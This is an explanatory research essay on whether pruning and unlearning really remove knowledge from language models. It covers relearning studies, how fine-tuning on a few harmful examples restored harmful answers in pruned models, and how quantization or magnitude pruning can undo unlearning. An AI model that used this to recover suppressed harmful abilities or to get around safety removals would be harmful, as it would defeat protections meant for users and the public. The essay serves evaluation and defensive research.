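Removing a fact may also leave much of the related knowledge in place. In companion research to the Anthropic study, researchers removed 15 of the 18 facts they tested, intervening on 44 to 273 neurons for each. 凤凰网 reports that when they suppressed the neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The model had apparently retained information about the kind of author the question called for, even though it had lost the name. A test that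 checked only whether the right name had disappeared would miss the wrong answer that replaced it.

### Training the behaviour back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested how quickly a pruned concept returns. They fine-tuned small language models for three passes through the data to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other kinds of words, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

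The table gives the F1 score for names of all kinds. This score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
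| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT could barely label names after pruning, but two epochs of training restored nearly all of that ability. The pruning was not very selective, since the model's F1 score fell by about 95% for places and 96% for names overall.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the neurons that responded most to places, so the ranking did not pick out the neurons that mattered most to this model's performance. After eight epochs, DistilGPT2 scored well above its starting point. It had evidently not finished learning the task before pruning, so part of its recovery came from more training.

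The concept returned in different parts of the network. The share of DistilBERT's most place-sensitive neurons in its last layer fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while the fourth layer's share rose from 14% to 20%. In the larger GPT-2, the most place-sensitive neurons ended up spread more evenly across the layers. A developer who watched only the pruned neurons would miss the concept's return.

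The neurons that took over tended to have already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two epochs of retraining, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they included both "Malaysian" and "Bronze", so the neuron had picked up place names while keeping some of its earlier role. Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

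This fast recovery doesn't prove that knowledge of place names survived pruning, because the model could have relearned the task from the training data, which has more than 7,000 labelled place names. Three epochs were enough to teach DistilBERT the task originally, and recovering in two epochs after pruning is about as fast. The experiment does show that pruning half of a small model's neurons gives little protection against someone who retrains it on the same task.

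Orgad and colleagues ran a more informative test by fine-tuning their pruned models on a few harmful requests and answers. This largely restored harmful answers. A few examples can teach a model to comply, but they can't supply the knowledge needed to answer unrelated requests. The pruned models must therefore have kept much of that knowledge, and pruning had mainly stopped them from using it to answer harmful requests.

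However, the recovery was incomplete. Some of the fine-tuned models imitated the structure of a harmful answer without including anything usable. Pruning may have destroyed some of the knowledge, or the brief fine-tuning may have only partly restored the model's access to it. Either way, this pruning would not reliably protect a model whose weights anyone can download and train.

Researchers often judge how much of a behaviour survived by how quickly the model recovers it. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), which studies image generators, treats unlearning as unreliable if a model can quickly recover the erased concept. But a model can also relearn something quickly because it knows a lot about related subjects. If it lost every fact about one novel but still knew the author's other books, it might relearn the plot from a few pages.

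Deeb and Roger proposed a test in 2024 that largely avoids this problem. The tester trains the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asks about others that can't be worked out from them. For example, if a model should have forgotten 100 unrelated dates, the tester might train it on 80 and ask for the other 20. The training can teach the model to answer questions about dates again, but correct answers about the other 20 have to come from what was already in the weights. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, accuracy on such facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

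Knowledge can also survive in parts of the network that a removal method doesn't change. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that erased knowledge often returns partly because existing methods leave the embedding layer unchanged. This layer converts each token into a list of numbers before the other layers process it. Pruning could have the same problem, because researchers usually prune only the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers.

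### When compression brings knowledge back

Relearning requires someone to train the model, but ordinary compression can undo unlearning by accident. The best evidence concerns quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested language models after applying unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the unlearning methods that also try to preserve general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

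A simple form of quantization replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest magnitude in the block of weights, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. If the largest magnitude is 0.8, then Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.310 to 0.318. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625. The old weight rounds to 0.3125 and the new one to 0.31875, so the change remains.

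Unlearning tends to make small changes because large ones damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that one common benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than half of Δ, the gap between rounding points, has a good chance of vanishing when the weights are rounded. If the weights are spread evenly between those points and Δ is 0.1, a change of 0.008 would vanish in 92% of them, and the other 8% would change by a full 0.1.

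To prevent quantization from restoring the behaviour, Zhang and colleagues made larger weight changes by raising the learning rate, and limited them to the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted data. This reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses curvature to find the weights that make forgetting fragile, and adds noise to them during training so that the result depends less on their exact values. Another method, *KUDA* (2026), stayed effective after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit model lost some general ability. Recovery after quantization is therefore a weakness of particular methods.

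Magnitude pruning could undo unlearning in a related way. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.004 to −0.010 to suppress an answer. If an engineer then prunes every weight with a magnitude of 0.02 or less, this weight becomes zero, which erases the correction. The weight does not return to 0.004, but if that old value mattered little, the model may behave much as it did before unlearning. A same-sized correction from 0.500 to 0.486 would survive this pruning. Quantization tends to erase small changes to any weight, whereas magnitude pruning erases any change that leaves a weight small enough to be pruned. Pruning should therefore undo unlearning only if the corrections that matter are mostly in small weights.

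Preliminary evidence suggests that pruning can partly restore knowledge a model was trained to forget. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a two-week project by someone new to research, tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about fictional authors. A model trained on all the authors gave the right answers an average probability of 0.881, and one never trained on the authors to be forgotten gave them 0.116. Unlearning with a method called NPO lowered the first model's probability to 0.209. Pruning 20% of the weights by magnitude then recovered 42% of the gap between 0.209 and 0.881, compared with 22% for 4-bit quantization. With two other unlearning methods, compression recovered 3% or less.

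Even the 42% was not enough to bring the facts back in the model's written answers to a sample of 20 questions, and the project ran each experiment only once. A useful control would be to prune the model that never saw these authors by the same amount, since any rise in its probabilities could not come from hidden knowledge. Another first research project, on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reported almost complete recovery with two of its three unlearning methods at 20% sparsity and with all three at 30%. Someone would need to repeat both projects on the same models to explain the difference.

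The order of pruning and unlearning also matters. Jia and colleagues, who used pruning to make unlearning more effective, pruned first, so the pruning could not delete the corrections made by unlearning.

Targeted pruning should be less vulnerable to later compression than these small corrections. A weight already at zero stays there under further magnitude pruning and also rounds to zero under the formula above. But compression changes the other weights, and some of those may help suppress the behaviour. Targeted pruning could also reveal something about what the developer removed, because *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) found that the positions of pruned weights in image generators can leak information about an erased concept.

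### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of removal starts with prompts that were not used to choose which weights to prune. These should include new topics, new wordings, jailbreaks, and questions that ask the model to recognize an answer instead of writing it. If the pruned behaviour is giving harmful answers, testers should also disable the model's refusals.

Random pruning provides a baseline if the random weights match the targeted ones in number, location and magnitude, as they did in Orgad and colleagues' controls. Retraining tests also need this baseline, because if a randomly pruned model learns new tasks as slowly as the targeted one, slow relearning reflects general damage and is little evidence that the behaviour is gone. Without the random results for DistilGPT2, for example, its drop from 0.434 to 0.385 would look like a successful removal of important neurons.

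Testers should also check for damage to related behaviours, such as a new reluctance to accept good corrections or to answer legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. These tests need examples from outside the preservation data, since the model may perform well on that data only because the method protected its behaviour there.

The retraining test is most useful when the pruned model is compared with one that never had the behaviour. Suppose the comparison model needs 1,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy on a subject the pruned model was meant to forget. If the pruned model needs only 20, much of the knowledge probably survived, but if it needs 900, probably little did. The two models should be the same size and have similar general abilities. The tester should also try several learning rates, because a badly chosen one can make any model look resistant to retraining.

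In 2026, Anthropic tested GRAM, a method that directs what a model learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology, into a separate module during training. Deleting the module removed the ability about as effectively as leaving the data out of training, without reducing general performance. When the researchers then trained the model on a small amount of malicious data, the ability was about as hard to recover as in a model trained on filtered data. GRAM has to be part of the original training, so it can't replace pruning in a finished model, but its results are a standard for judging pruning.

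For many behaviours, testers can't find a comparison model that never learned the behaviour. For example, nearly every large language model was trained on enough web text to have some ability to write harmful answers. Testers can instead use Deeb and Roger's approach, which is to retrain the pruned model and then ask it for facts that the retraining data doesn't contain. This is harder for a tendency such as sycophancy, which involves no separate facts to hold back. Testers can still compare how quickly the pruned model and a randomly pruned one return to the behaviour, but this can't show whether the knowledge behind it was erased.

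Finally, testers should compress the pruned model as its users are likely to, then repeat the tests. Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models passed at full precision, but 4-bit copies still held most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.
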